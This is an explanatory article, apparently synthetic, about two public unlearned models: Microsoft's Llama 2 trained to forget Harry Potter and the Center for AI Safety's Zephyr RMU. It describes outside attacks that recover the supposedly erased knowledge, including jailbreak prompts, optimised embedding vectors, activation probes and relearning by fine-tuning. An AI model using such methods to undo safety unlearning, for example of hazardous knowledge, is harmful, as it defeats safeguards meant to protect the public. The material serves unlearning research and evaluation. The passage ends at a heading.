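# What happened to publicly released unlearned models: the Harry Potter Llama 2 and Zephyr RMU

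## What is an unlearned checkpoint, and why were these two published?

Machine unlearning means changing a trained AI model so that it behaves as if it had never seen certain data, or as if it lacked certain knowledge. Interest in it first grew out of privacy law. It widened with large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, because developers train these on huge amounts of internet text, including copyrighted books, personal details and material that could help someone build a weapon. Removing any of this from a finished model is hard. In October 2023 Microsoft published a language model that its researchers had trained to forget the Harry Potter novels. In April 2024 the Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit, published one it had trained to lose hazardous knowledge of biosecurity and cybersecurity. Anyone could download either model, so outsiders could check whether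 the knowledge was gone.

### Weights, checkpoints and the Hub

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a fixed procedure for combining them. The procedure takes in text, split into short units called tokens, and produces a probability for every possible next token. Picking a token and repeating the step produces a passage of writing. What the model learns in training is spread across its weights, so an engineer can't look up an entry for Ron Weasley and delete it.

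Developers first set a model's weights in a long stage called pretraining. For Llama 2 7B, Meta's model with about seven billion weights, pretraining took more than 184,000 GPU-hours (hours of work on a specialised chip), according to *Who's Harry Potter?* (Eldan and Russinovich, 2023), the paper behind Microsoft's release. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on much less text, which changes the weights slightly. Eldan and Russinovich made their Harry Potter model with only one or two GPU-hours of fine-tuning.

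A checkpoint is a saved file of a model's weights. Microsoft's *Llama2-7b-WhoIsHarryPotter* is a single file of 27 gigabytes, about four bytes per weight. The Center for AI Safety's *Zephyr_RMU* is three files totaling about 14.5 gigabytes, roughly two bytes per weight. People who want to run a model on an ordinary computer often quantize it, which means rounding the weights to even fewer bits.

Both checkpoints are on the Hugging Face Hub, a website where companies, universities and hobbyists share models. Each model there has a repository, which holds the weights, configuration files, a licence, a dated history of changes and usually a model card, a page where the publisher describes the model. The Hub also shows which models a model is derived from. For instance, the page for OPTML Group's *Reva* lists it as a fine-tune of Zephyr 7B beta, which is a fine-tune of Mistral 7B, a model from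 the French company Mistral AI. Zephyr RMU is derived from the same two models.

### What unlearning aims at

Eldan and Russinovich define the goal of unlearning in terms of data. If a developer has trained a model on a dataset *X* and needs to remove the influence of one part, *Y*, the ideal result is the model that the same training would have produced on *X* \ *Y*, that is, on everything except *Y*. Retraining from scratch would produce this model, but in their announcement they put the cost for very large models at tens of millions of dollars or more. Approximate unlearning instead modifies the trained model to try to make it behave like the ideal one.

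The usual name for *Y* is the forget set. Training a model to do badly on the forget set can easily damage everything else, so many methods add a retain set, text on which the model should go on behaving as before. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, the paper behind Zephyr RMU, combine the two in one quantity for training to minimise:

*L* = *L*_forget + α · *L*_retain

The first term falls as the model's internal response to the forget set moves away from the original. The second rises as the response to the retain set drifts, and α sets how much that drift counts. Their forget set was biology papers and documents from the code-sharing site GitHub, chosen because they were close to the topics of WMDP, a multiple-choice test of knowledge related to biological, chemical and cyber weapons. Their retain set was Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They had also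 gathered ordinary biology and computing texts as retain data, but the method worked better when the retain set was unlike the forget set, since closely related text risked teaching the unwanted material back. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) still uses the WMDP texts and Wikitext. Eldan and Russinovich trained only on the Harry Potter material, with altered targets and no separate retain set, and checked general ability afterwards.

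Nobody had the ideal model to compare either release against. Eldan and Russinovich could not have built it because they had no access to Llama 2's training data. Li and colleagues treated their forget set as a sample. They wanted the model to lose a whole field of hazardous knowledge, including parts the sample did not cover, rather than particular documents.

The retraining ideal is also an imperfect fit for the Harry Potter model. A Llama 2 that had never seen the novels would still have read about them in encyclopedias, reviews and fan discussions, and would presumably identify Harry Potter as a fictional wizard. A sample answer on the model card, which Microsoft also carries in its Azure catalogue, describes him as a 25-year-old Australian with type 1 diabetes. In the paper, Eldan and Russinovich describe the loss of Wikipedia-level knowledge as an unwanted side effect that a little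 further training could repair, but on the card Microsoft counts that knowledge among the things erased. A tester who gets the model to name Hogwarts as a school has therefore found a failure by the card's standard, but something much less serious by the paper's.

### Removal and suppression

Unlearning can succeed either by removing knowledge from the weights or by suppressing it, which leaves the knowledge in the weights but keeps it from coming out in ordinary use.

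Eldan and Russinovich illustrate the difference with a shortcut they rejected. A model represents each token by a list of numbers, its embedding. If the embedding of "Harry" were replaced with that of a generic name such as "Jon", the model would answer a question about Harry as if it were about some unremarkable Jon. This would only suppress the knowledge, because the rest of the weights would still hold the whole story, and a user could get it out by switching the names in the prompt and translating the answer back. Eldan and Russinovich wanted to break the link between Harry Potter and things like magic or Hogwarts.

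*Who's Harry Potter?* claims that fine-tuning erases the text from the model's memory "whenever it is prompted with its context". This describes how the model responds to prompts and leaves open what remains in the weights. The Center for AI Safety's announcement of *The WMDP Benchmark* makes a stronger claim. It says that existing safeguards train a model to suppress hazardous knowledge or refuse requests, while unlearning removes the knowledge from the model altogether.

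Asking the model direct questions can't show whether knowledge was removed or only suppressed, because both produce the same wrong answers. But if a small amount of further training brings back facts that the new training text did not contain, those facts must have been in the weights all along. This kind of recovery is called relearning. *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* (Hu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) reports that training an unlearned model on general encyclopedia-style information about the Harry Potter series could make it reproduce memorised text word for word. The paper's claim is about existing unlearning approaches in general, not Microsoft's model in particular, but it is a strong reason not to take wrong answers as proof of removal.

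### Behind an interface, and on someone else's disk

Many commercial models stay on the developer's servers, and users reach them through a website or an API. Users see only the model's text and perhaps some token probabilities, and the developer can filter requests, close accounts and quickly replace the model. For such a developer, suppressing knowledge may work almost as well as removing it, if the suppression holds up against whatever people type.

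Someone who has the checkpoint can also read the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes, and train a simple classifier (a probe) on them to check whether they encode the right answer. They can train the model further, or quantize its weights, which rounds away small differences between the original model and the unlearned one. No filter blocks them, and the publisher cannot recall copies that people have downloaded. If unlearning only suppressed the knowledge, the suppression has to withstand all of these methods.

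Li and colleagues say that their method does not meet that standard. They designed it for models behind an interface, where the provider unlearns the hazardous material before serving the model and reserves the unrestricted version for approved users such as security professionals. They also tested whether further training could undo unlearning. They unlearned hazardous knowledge from Mistral 7B, Zephyr's ancestor, using CUT, the method that an earlier version of their paper describes in place of RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning). When they then trained the model further, the lost cybersecurity performance came back. They write in their limitations section that malicious actors can trivially reintroduce unlearned information when the weights are public.

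Publishing the weights carried little risk because the original Zephyr 7B beta was already on the Hub, and anyone who wanted the hazardous knowledge could download that model instead. The same goes for Llama 2 and its knowledge of Harry Potter. Recovering knowledge from either unlearned model gives an attacker nothing new, but it provides evidence about unlearning, a method other developers might rely on when no unrestricted original is public.

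### The two releases

| | Harry Potter model | Zephyr RMU |
|---|---|---|
| Repository | microsoft/Llama2-7b-WhoIsHarryPotter | cais/Zephyr_RMU |
| Publisher | Microsoft | Center for AI Safety |
| Date | 3–4 October 2023 | 23 April 2024 (model card) |
| Base model | Llama 2 7B Chat | Zephyr 7B beta |
| Licence | Microsoft research licence | MIT |
| Knowledge to lose | the Harry Potter series | hazardous biosecurity and cybersecurity knowledge |

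The Microsoft repository's history begins on 3 October 2023. Eldan and Russinovich, of Microsoft Research and the Azure cloud division, announced the work a day later. They started from a concern about copyright. Several sources had claimed that Llama 2's training data included books3, a collection containing the Harry Potter novels and novels by one of the two researchers. They wanted to know what a developer could do after training a model and then realising that some of the data had to be removed.

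Microsoft says on the model card that it published the model mainly so that the community could test the technique and help improve it. The card describes the model as a proof of concept, for research purposes only, and warns of a few minor leaks. In the announcement, Eldan and Russinovich ask readers to "try to recover the erased knowledge and share your findings". In their paper, they compare checking an unlearned model to jailbreaking, the search for prompts that get around a model's safety training, and conclude that adversarial attempts by outsiders are the best test. They concede that their own evaluation, which relies mostly on prompts and completions, could miss other ways of extracting information, such as from token probabilities.

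Nothing comparable accompanies Zephyr RMU. The card, the Center for AI Safety's *Zephyr RMU*, contains the name of the base model, links to the code and the training texts, four benchmark scores and a request to cite the paper. It has no statement of intended use, list of limitations or invitation to test. It puts the word "unlearned" in quotation marks without explaining why. The closest thing to a stated purpose is in the paper, where Li and colleagues say that they release their datasets, code and models together to enable further research on unlearning hazardous knowledge. The hope stated in the announcement, that the benchmark will help policymakers, developers and researchers, does not extend to the checkpoint. Since Li and colleagues recommend unlearning for models behind an interface, Zephyr RMU is probably best understood as a model for researchers to study, not as an example of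 the recommended use.

Microsoft released its model under its own research licence, while the Center for AI Safety chose the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, modify and redistribute the model, including commercially.

### Three kinds of evidence

Some studies relevant to these two releases examine the published file itself. *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow*, for example, compares Zephyr 7B beta with Zephyr RMU directly, so its results apply to the checkpoint people can download. Other studies re-run the same method, often on a different model. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* compares its own method with RMU on Phi-1.5B, a much smaller model, and the Mistral 7B experiment by Li and colleagues was a re-run of CUT. A re-run can give different results from the published file because settings vary so much. For CUT, Li and colleagues set α to 5,000 on Zephyr and to 7 on the larger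 Yi-34B. A third group studies other unlearning methods, such as the one Siddiqui (2025) proposes in *From Dormant to Deleted* for resisting relearning. These studies can show that a weakness is common or that a different design avoids it, but they cannot establish what either checkpoint still contains.

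## How was Harry Potter removed from Llama 2, and what did the authors claim?

Eldan and Russinovich wanted a subject on which outsiders could easily check the result. According to MediaPost's *How Harry Potter At Hogwarts Helped Microsoft AI Researchers Prove A Point*, Russinovich told Bloomberg that almost anyone can think of a prompt that tests whether a model can recall the Harry Potter books, and that even people who haven't read them know some of the plot. Llama 2 had the material in its weights. In their announcement, Eldan and Russinovich report that it responded to the prompt "When Harry went back to school that fall," with a detailed story set in J.K. Rowling's world.

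### Why reversing the training fails

In ordinary training, the model assigns a probability *p* to the next token in a text. The training loss is −log *p*, and each step adjusts the weights to lower it. An obvious way to make the model forget the text is to adjust the weights to raise the loss instead. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Who's Harry Potter*, describe this as the mainstream approach to unlearning in language models.

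Eldan and Russinovich found that penalising the model for predicting the correct next word was an unpromising way to make it forget the novels. Suppose Harry walks up to someone and says "Hello. My name is", and the next word in the book is "Harry". A model can predict this because people usually follow that phrase with their own name, and the name has just appeared. Penalising the prediction damages the model's handling of "my name is" and does very little to remove its knowledge of the story. Most words in a novel can likewise be predicted from ordinary English.

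Reversal also works badly on sentences that do depend on the books. After "Harry Potter's two best friends are", Llama 2 puts nearly all of its probability on "Ron" or "Hermione". The gradient of the loss with respect to a token's score is proportional to 1 − *p*, where *p* is the token's probability. When "Ron" is at 99%, the gradient is only a hundredth of its maximum, so it takes many steps to lower that probability, and then "Hermione" replaces "Ron". To avoid both names, the model has to be trained toward a sensible alternative. Eldan and Russinovich therefore tried to estimate, for every token in the books, what a model that had never seen them would have predicted, which they call the generic prediction.

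### How they estimated the generic predictions

They first fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat for three passes over about 3.1 million tokens, of which 2.1 million were the novels and the rest were synthetic discussions, blog posts and encyclopedia-style entries about them. The resulting model, which they call the reinforced model, brings up Harry Potter more readily than the original does. A token that scores higher in the reinforced model than in the original is probably related to the books.

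These scores are logits, the raw numbers that a model computes for every token in its vocabulary before converting them into probabilities. Eldan and Russinovich combine the logits of the two models like this:

*v*_generic = *v*_baseline − α · ReLU(*v*_reinforced − *v*_baseline)

Each *v* is a list of logits, one for each token, and the baseline is the original Llama 2. ReLU turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones alone. With α set to 5, the formula subtracts five times any increase that the extra training caused in a token's logit from its baseline logit, and leaves the baseline logit unchanged if the training lowered it.

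Eldan and Russinovich found that the formula alone had no effect on basic prompts such as "Harry Potter's best friends are". When a passage contains the name of a major character, the original model already assigns the book's next word a probability close to 1, so further training on the books can hardly raise it.

They therefore had GPT-4 extract expressions peculiar to the books and propose a generic counterpart for each, such as "Jon" for "Harry". The resulting dictionary had about 1,500 entries. Eldan and Russinovich cut the text into blocks of 512 tokens, replaced every dictionary term, and ran the original Llama 2 on the rewritten blocks. In the full procedure, *v*_baseline comes from the rewritten passage and *v*_reinforced from the unaltered one, although the formula doesn't show this.

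The token with the highest value in *v*_generic becomes the training label for that position. Eldan and Russinovich then fine-tuned the original Llama 2 for two passes, with the real text of the books as input and the generic labels as targets. This trained the model to continue a passage about Harry as the original would continue a passage about Jon. For ordinary words like "and" or "the", the label is usually what the model would have predicted anyway, so training changes little there, which is probably why they didn't need a retain set.

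### One sentence worked through

This table shows logits for three possible next words after "Harry Potter studies". The logits are invented, and only the arithmetic follows the paper.

| Invented logits | "magic" | "law" | "art" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama 2, original sentence | 10.0 | 6.0 | 5.5 |
| Reinforced model, original sentence | 10.5 | 5.0 | 5.6 |
| Original Llama 2, sentence about "Jon" | 4.0 | 6.0 | 5.5 |
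| *v*_generic without the name change | 7.5 | 6.0 | 5.0 |
| *v*_generic with the name change | −28.5 | 6.0 | 5.0 |

Without the name change, the reinforced model scores "magic" only 0.5 higher than the baseline does, so "magic" loses 5 × 0.5 = 2.5 and still has the highest score, 7.5. "Magic" would be the label, and fine-tuning would teach the model what it already does. With the name change, the baseline score for "magic" is 4.0. The reinforced model's score is 6.5 higher, so the penalty is 32.5 and "magic" drops to −28.5. "Law" becomes the label. Its score fell in the reinforced model, and ReLU sets that fall to zero. Without ReLU, "law" would have gained five points only because the reinforced model gives other words higher scores.

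In this sentence the name change alone would have been enough, since "law" is already the most likely next word when the sentence is about Jon. The reinforced model presumably helps more where the dictionary doesn't replace a clue to the books, such as newspaper photographs that move. Eldan and Russinovich also tried the dictionary alone, by setting α to zero. They could reduce knowledge of the books just as much that way, but the model did worse on general tests. On WinoGrande, a test of which noun a pronoun refers to, it scored 0.61, compared with 0.657 for the combined method.

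### Problems with the name change

Changing names produces some inconsistent labels. If Harry introduces himself in the book, the original model predicts "Jon" from the rewritten passage, so fine-tuning teaches the new model that Harry says his name is Jon. Eldan and Russinovich noticed this and partly worked around it by leaving repeated names out of the loss.

Liu and colleagues attribute the problem to the method's design. In their analysis, a model's knowledge of a person affects both the text it receives and the text it predicts. Swapping the name estimates what the model would write if that person's facts were different, but a single swap gives only one set of alternative facts. They average the predictions over several replacement names, change the replacement back to the original name in the output, and instruct the model to use the replacement's facts. In their experiments, averaging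 over names was essential for reducing invented answers. Those experiments covered real people from Wikipedia, and authors and their books, so they provide evidence about the method but no direct evidence about Microsoft's published file.

Their result bears on Eldan and Russinovich's claim, in the announcement, that the new model's tendency to make things up about Harry Potter is an inherent trait of Llama 2 and not a byproduct of unlearning. This seems only partly right. Llama 2 invents details about people it has no information on, but every label in the fine-tuning is a fluent continuation of a story, and nothing in the procedure trains the model to say that it doesn't know who Harry Potter is.

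### What they reported

Eldan and Russinovich write in their abstract that the fine-tuning took about one GPU-hour. The longer account gives 30 minutes on four Nvidia A100s, or two GPU-hours, and Microsoft repeats that figure on the model card. Both figures probably exclude the training of the reinforced model, which took three passes over the same text, and the calls to GPT-4.

Their most striking illustration uses the sentence from the worked example. After "Harry Potter studies", the original model gives "magic" a probability of 0.2241. After 120 fine-tuning steps, that probability is 0.0000 and has moved to words like "at", "the" and "law". The zero probably stands for any value below a cut-off, because in their tables for other prompts, values drop from 0.01 or 0.02 to exactly 0.0000 within twenty steps, with almost nothing in between. Some associations faded more slowly. In a sentence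 about the scar on a character's head, the probability of the first half of "forehead" fell from 1.0000 to 0.1897, while that of "hand" rose to 0.6210.

Their main results table reports benchmark scores for general ability alongside Familiarity, their measure of how much knowledge of the books a model's output reveals. Each benchmark score is the fraction of questions answered correctly.

| Fine-tuning steps | 0 | 20 | 80 | 120 |
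|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity (completions) | 0.290 | 0.040 | 0.007 | 0.007 |
| Familiarity (probabilities) | 0.244 | 0.062 | 0.011 | 0.006 |
| ARC-challenge (hard school science) | 0.440 | 0.431 | 0.416 | 0.414 |
| ARC-easy (easier school science) | 0.744 | 0.746 | 0.728 | 0.724 |
| BoolQ (yes/no questions on a passage) | 0.807 | 0.802 | 0.798 | 0.796 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation) | 0.577 | 0.569 | 0.560 | 0.557 |
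| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 0.338 | 0.336 | 0.334 | 0.328 |
| PIQA (everyday physical sense) | 0.767 | 0.775 | 0.762 | 0.760 |
| WinoGrande (pronouns) | 0.663 | 0.676 | 0.665 | 0.657 |

The largest loss over 120 steps is 2.6 percentage points, on ARC-challenge, and the average over the seven benchmarks is about 1.4. These results support the claim that general ability is almost unaffected, at least for the abilities the benchmarks cover. None of them tests knowledge of other fantasy novels or British folklore, where unintended damage would be most likely.

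It is unclear which settings produced the model Microsoft published. Microsoft's model card gives 120 fine-tuning steps, but its seven benchmark scores for the unlearned model exactly match the paper's 80-step column. Either someone copied the wrong column or the published file is the 80-step version. Between 80 and 120 steps, the completion-based Familiarity score doesn't change, while the probability-based one falls from 0.011 to 0.006. The number of training tokens is also unclear. Microsoft gives 4 million, but the paper's batch settings imply about 7.9 million over 120 steps.

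Eldan and Russinovich also tried the method on Phi-1.5, a Microsoft model with 1.3 billion weights that was originally trained only on synthetic data, after mixing the Harry Potter material into its training data. The original Phi-1.5 could have served as a rough stand-in for the ideal retrained model because it had not been trained on that material. They report figures only for Llama and describe the Phi-1.5 results as qualitatively very similar.

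### How Familiarity works

Each of the 300 test prompts started as a 300-word passage drawn at random from the books. GPT-4 turned it into a sentence for the model to finish, with clues that ranged from the names of main characters to obscure details. The model under test completed the sentence, and GPT-4 compared the completion with the prompt, looking for references that the prompt had not already supplied. It placed each completion in one of four groups:

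- explicit names or details unique to the books
- details typical of the books' themes, such as wizards, with no hint of them in the prompt
- something that could be a lucky guess
- no familiarity at all

Only completions in the top two groups count towards the score, and an explicit detail weighs five times as much as a thematic one. In *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs*, Lynch, Guo and colleagues (2024), who got the evaluation prompts from Eldan, add 1 for each explicit detail and 0.2 for each thematic one, then divide by the number of completions. By that rule, a score of 0.007 corresponds to about two explicit details in 300 completions, or ten thematic ones. *Guardrail Baselines for Unlearning in LLMs* (Thaker, Maurya and colleagues, 2024) treats the score as running from 0 to 5. If the published numbers were averages on that scale, the original Llama 2 would have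 produced an explicit detail in at most 17 of the 300 completions, which is hard to reconcile with the thorough knowledge that Eldan and Russinovich attribute to it. Lynch and colleagues' rule is therefore more likely to be right.

The second Familiarity row in the table is based on token probabilities rather than a judge. For 30 of the prompts, Eldan and Russinovich sorted the likely next tokens by hand into book-specific and generic ones, then averaged the total probability that the model gave to the book-specific ones.

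Completions are a natural test because most people use a language model by typing something and reading what follows, but the method also trains the model on completions. The fine-tuning teaches it to continue passages from the books without book-specific words. The Familiarity prompts are modelled on passages from the same books, and the score rises when those words appear. Lynch and colleagues object to this overlap, and when they replaced the completions with trivia questions, most of the gap between the two models disappeared. Eldan and Russinovich also used GPT-4's judgments of completions while searching for good settings, so they chose the model partly by the same score they later used to evaluate it.

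Prompting alone can also lower the score. Thaker and colleagues gave the ordinary Llama 2 7B Chat the same 300 prompts, each preceded by a short instruction to answer as if it had never known the series, and the score fell by half. Fine-tuning lowered the score considerably more, even after 20 steps, and the instruction also reduced performance on HellaSwag from 0.577 to 0.189.

### What the authors conceded

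Eldan and Russinovich found a small number of leaks themselves. When asked for famous fictional schools, the unlearned model still lists Hogwarts, though it attributes the school to a "Harry Hex" series by Sarah Pinborough. It also still gives "Mudblood" as the wizarding world's insult for people with non-magical parents. They argue that all the leaks are Wikipedia-level knowledge that doesn't require having read the novels. They attribute the leaks to training text that left out parts of the Harry Potter world beyond the books, such as the merchandise and the theme park. That explanation fits Hogwarts and "Mudblood" poorly, because both appear throughout the novels.

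They also have doubts about the measurements. GPT-4 was inaccurate at judging completions, so they inspected the final model's completions by hand as well. They acknowledge that testing with prompts and completions could miss knowledge that other methods would extract.

Their third reservation is that the novels' many invented names and phrases probably made unlearning easier, because they mark where the procedure should intervene. Non-fiction has fewer of them and often conveys ideas or cultural perspectives that a dictionary of replacements would not capture. GPT-4's familiarity with Harry Potter also helped to build the dictionary, an advantage that a more obscure text might not offer. Early experiments suggested that GPT-4 could still pick out the important terms without such knowledge, and the authors speculate that simple counts of unusual phrases could also help. They did not test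 either idea thoroughly.

In *Obliviate*, Russinovich and Salem (2025) later pursued a much narrower goal. They try to stop a model from reproducing a text word for word while leaving it able to answer questions about Harry Potter. At regular intervals in a memorised passage, they train the model towards its next-best candidate tokens, and they hold its predictions steady everywhere else. They tested four newer models on excerpts from ten well-known books, including the first Harry Potter novel. After the training, the longest word sequence the models shared with the original was two to five words. Russinovich and Salem argue that this goal is simpler than unlearning and closer to what AI companies need for copyright. They claim protection only in ordinary use, and accept that a determined attacker might still extract the text.

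## What did outside tests find in the Harry Potter model?

Outside researchers started testing the model the month it came out. In *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models*, Shi, Ajith and colleagues (2023) built a tool to detect whether a text was in a model's training data and used Microsoft's release as a case study. They link to Microsoft's repository, so their results apply to the published file.

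### Continuing the story and answering questions

Their tool, Min-K% Prob, estimates whether a model has seen a text in training. An unseen text usually contains a few words to which the model gives very low probabilities, and a text from the training data contains fewer. The tool takes the 20% of tokens with the lowest probabilities and averages the logarithms of those probabilities. A high average suggests that the model has seen the text, but the test is only a rough guide. On Wikipedia articles from before and after the models' training, it averaged 0.72 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

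Shi and colleagues cut the first four novels into about 1,000 passages of 512 words and scored each one with both the unlearned model and the original Llama 2 7B Chat. The two scores were within about 15% of each other for 188 passages, which they took as a sign that unlearning might have failed there. They gave the unlearned model the first 200 words of each of these passages, sampled 20 continuations, and had GPT-4 rate their similarity to the real story from 1 to 5. For 10 passages, at least one continuation scored 4 or higher. The paper also says that 5.3% of completions reached that level, but 10 out of 188 is 5.3%, so the percentage probably counts passages, not the 3,760 completions.

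They also had GPT-4 write 1,000 questions about the series, and the tool picked out 103. The unlearned model's answers to those contained, on average, 23% of the words in the reference answer, compared with 10% for the other questions. The model correctly gave Aragog as the name of Hagrid's spider and Accio as the spell that summons objects. Other answers gave the right fact but attributed it to the wrong book. For example, the model described "Alohomora" as a spell for unlocking doors but placed it in a "Magic for Good" series by John G. Hartness. Eldan and Russinovich had seen the same thing when the model attributed Hogwarts to a "Harry Hex" series. The fine-tuning seems to have changed the title and author that the model connects with these facts more than the facts themselves.

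The questions are better evidence than the stories that the model still knew the books. A model is very unlikely to guess "Aragog", although it could guess "dragon" for a creature that guards treasure. Shi and colleagues do not report story continuations from the original Llama 2 or from a model that had never read the books, so it is hard to say how unusual 10 close matches are. Their selection of passages is also ambiguous, because the two models may score a passage alike simply because Llama 2 never knew it well.

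### Attacking the input

Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues also tested the published model in *Soft Prompt Threats* (February 2024). They said it was the only unlearned language model available to the public at the time. They wrote 55 simple questions with GPT-4, checked them by hand, and counted an answer as correct if it contained the right keyword. The original Llama 2 answered 19 questions correctly (34.5%), and the unlearned model answered 2 (3.6%).

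Schwinn and colleagues then attacked the unlearned model through its embeddings. A typed question reaches the model only as embeddings of real tokens, but someone who has the weights can feed in any list of numbers, including ones that match no word. Without changing the weights, they added between 1 and 20 of these free vectors after each question and adjusted them over 100 steps to make the model start its reply with an agreeable phrase such as "Yes, Harry's godfather is". After every step they let the model finish its reply. They counted a question as answered if the right keyword appeared in any of the replies, reasoning that a model that has lost a fact should not reveal it however often someone asks. In one version they also read off a reply from every layer, not only the last.

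| Test on the 55 questions | Answered correctly |
|---|---|
| Original Llama 2, one reply each | 34.5% |
| Unlearned model, one reply each | 3.6% |
| Unlearned model, 100 random samples each | 27.8% |
| Unlearned model, optimised vectors, last layer | 25.5% |
| Unlearned model, optimised vectors, all layers | 30.9% |
| The same, on questions not used to optimise the vectors | 28.6% |
| Unlearned model, optimised vectors and repeated sampling | 38.2% |

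An attack like this could in principle put the answers into the model instead of drawing them out. To guard against this, Schwinn and colleagues used target phrases that did not contain the answers. They also optimised vectors on a quarter of the questions and found that these worked nearly as well on the other three quarters. For example, a vector optimised to make the model agree that it knows who Harry's friends are can't contain the name of the village near Hogwarts.

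The comparison with the original model is less fair because the unlearned model had at least 100 attempts at each question and the original had one. The 38.2% therefore doesn't mean that the attacked model contained more of this knowledge than Llama 2. On average, 3.6% of individual replies were right with random sampling and 9.7% with the optimised vectors, counting the attempts that produced the agreeable opening. A reader who didn't already know the answer would have had trouble picking it out. The test works well for finding out what is still in the model, but it is a poor guide to what a curious user would learn from it.

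Without an attack, the model's replies were often strange. When prompted for the name of Harry's godfather, it produced a passage about *The Cuckoo's Calling* by Robert Galbraith, a pen name of J.K. Rowling.

### Eight tests on one model

Lynch and colleagues published the broadest set of tests later the same month. They had surveyed 17 earlier papers on unlearning and found that none had tried jailbreak prompts or other languages, and only one had checked whether a little fine-tuning would bring the knowledge back. They don't link to the model they tested, but it was almost certainly the published file, since no other unlearned model was public, although they had also corresponded with Eldan.

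Lynch and colleagues first measured Familiarity, a GPT-4-judged score for how much a completion reveals about the books. The unlearned model scored 0.09, 77% below the original, so the original scored about 0.39. Eldan and Russinovich had reported 0.007 for the unlearned model and 0.290 for the original, a drop of about 98%. The drops might differ because Lynch and colleagues used a newer version of GPT-4 that scores more generously. Their scores are higher by roughly the same amount for both models, about 0.08 and 0.10. If part of every score is false alarms, the true drop is larger than 77%.

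*Harry Potter is Still Here!* (To and Le, 2025) later found evidence of such false alarms. To and Le ran Eldan and Russinovich's judging prompt on 50 answers with GPT-4o mini, a smaller OpenAI model, and only 28% of what it flagged actually referred to the books. A different judge may do better, but the result is a reason to trust comparisons between two models more than any single Familiarity score.

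Lynch and colleagues then tried several ways to raise the unlearned model's score, and tested the original Llama 2 the same way each time. When they had GPT-4 translate the prompts into Spanish and Russian, both models scored much lower, and the unlearned model still scored below the original. The researchers took this as a sign that the forgetting carried over to other languages, but noted that Llama 2 is too weak in those languages for a firm conclusion. Two jailbreak prompts, one telling the model that it knew everything about the series and one appealing to memories of a grandmother, raised the unlearned model's score modestly.

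Putting the opening lines of the first novel or a summary of the series before the prompt also raised the score, both in absolute terms and relative to Llama 2. Lynch and colleagues tried to keep the answers to the test prompts out of the summaries, but even the short one names Hermione Granger, Ron Weasley, Hogwarts and Lord Voldemort. If the judge saw the original prompt without the summary, a model could have gained points by repeating those names. This test is therefore weaker evidence of what remains in the weights than the jailbreaks are.

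The outside testers' results changed most when they stopped asking the models to complete text. They used GPT-4 to write 1,239 trivia questions and asked them in two forms. In the first, the model chose between a true and a false answer, labeled A and B, and the gap between the unlearned model and the original was much smaller than on the Familiarity test. In the second, the model answered in a sentence, which GPT-4 graded, and the unlearned model did slightly better than the original. The testers' explanation is that the fine-tuning trained the model to avoid words from the books, and it can answer "B" without using any.

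That explanation covers the A-or-B questions but not the short answers, where the model has to produce names. It also leaves a conflict with Schwinn and colleagues, who saw correct answers to direct questions fall from 19 to 2. The conflict may come from how the questions were formatted. Some replies that Schwinn and colleagues print begin with blank lines or trail off into computer code, as a chat model's replies often do when a question lacks the usual formatting. The original model's 34.5% is also low for questions as easy as who Harry's two best friends are. If the format was a poor fit, it may have hurt the unlearned model more. Neither result is a general measure of how well the model answers questions about Harry Potter.

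Lynch and colleagues also looked for damage to nearby subjects, which Eldan and Russinovich's benchmarks had not covered. They wrote 45 to 50 prompts on each of five subjects: English mythology, Dungeons and Dragons, *The Lord of the Rings*, *The Wizard of Oz* and the making of the Harry Potter films. Familiarity fell in four of the five, and they reported significant losses in English mythology and film production. The film result is doubtful evidence of unintended damage, because a model that had forgotten Harry Potter would be expected to know less about the films too. The mythology result is stronger evidence, and such a loss would be expected from the method, since the training labels steer the model away from anything that sounds like the books.

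### Reading answers from the activations

Lynch and colleagues also used probes, simple classifiers trained on activations, because a language model's activations can contain a fact even when the model writes something else. They gave each model their A-or-B questions, recorded the activations at the last token of each question, and trained one probe per layer. If a probe does well on questions it was not trained on, the activations must contain something that separates true answers from false ones.

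The testers used two kinds of probe. A supervised probe learns from questions labelled with the correct answer. An unsupervised probe trains without labels and looks for a direction in the model's activations that behaves consistently when a statement is compared with its opposite. On the easy questions, where the false answers were less plausible, both kinds did about as well on the unlearned model as on Llama 2, and both beat Llama 2's own answers. With the harder false answers, the supervised probes did somewhat worse on the unlearned model than on Llama 2 but still beat Llama 2's own answers. The unsupervised probes gave unclear results on both models.

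Probes can succeed even if the model doesn't store the fact being tested. When the false answers in the easy set are less closely tied to Harry Potter, a probe might score well by picking whichever answer sounds more like a wizarding story. That could probably work even on a model never trained on the novels. This shortcut is less useful on the hard set, so the result there is more convincing. A stronger check would be to train the same probes on a model of similar size that was not trained on the books. Lynch and colleagues compared the unlearned model only with the original.

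### Relearning and the control problem

Relearning tests have a similar problem. Suppose a tester trains the unlearned model on a chapter that names Hagrid's spider, Aragog, and the model can then name the spider. The fact may have been in the weights all along, or the model may have learned it from the chapter. A tester can control for this by asking only about facts that the new text does not contain, or by giving the same training to a model that never had the knowledge and subtracting what that model learns.

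Lynch and colleagues fine-tuned the model on five-sentence excerpts from the first three novels, using 800 sentences in one run and 8,000 in another, about 1% and 10% of the whole series. To imitate an attacker without much computing power, they trained only a low-rank adapter, a small set of extra weights. The Familiarity test covers all seven books, and the first three are the shortest, so most of the test passages presumably came from books outside the training text. But Dumbledore and Snape appear throughout the series. A model that learned their names from the first book could use them to complete a scene from the sixth, and the judge would count the names as explicit knowledge.

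They also gave the original Llama 2 the same fine-tuning. After 8,000 sentences, the unlearned model came close to Llama 2's score before fine-tuning, but it did not catch up with the fine-tuned Llama 2. This rules out the idea that the fine-tuning had simply undone the unlearning. Measuring how much of the gain was relearning would have required a model that had never been trained on the books, and Llama 2 already had been.

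The experiment by Hu and colleagues is better designed on this point, though their result isn't specific to Microsoft's released model. They trained on encyclopedia-style text that doesn't contain the novels' sentences, so the model can't have learned those sentences from that text.

### Ten questions on an iMac

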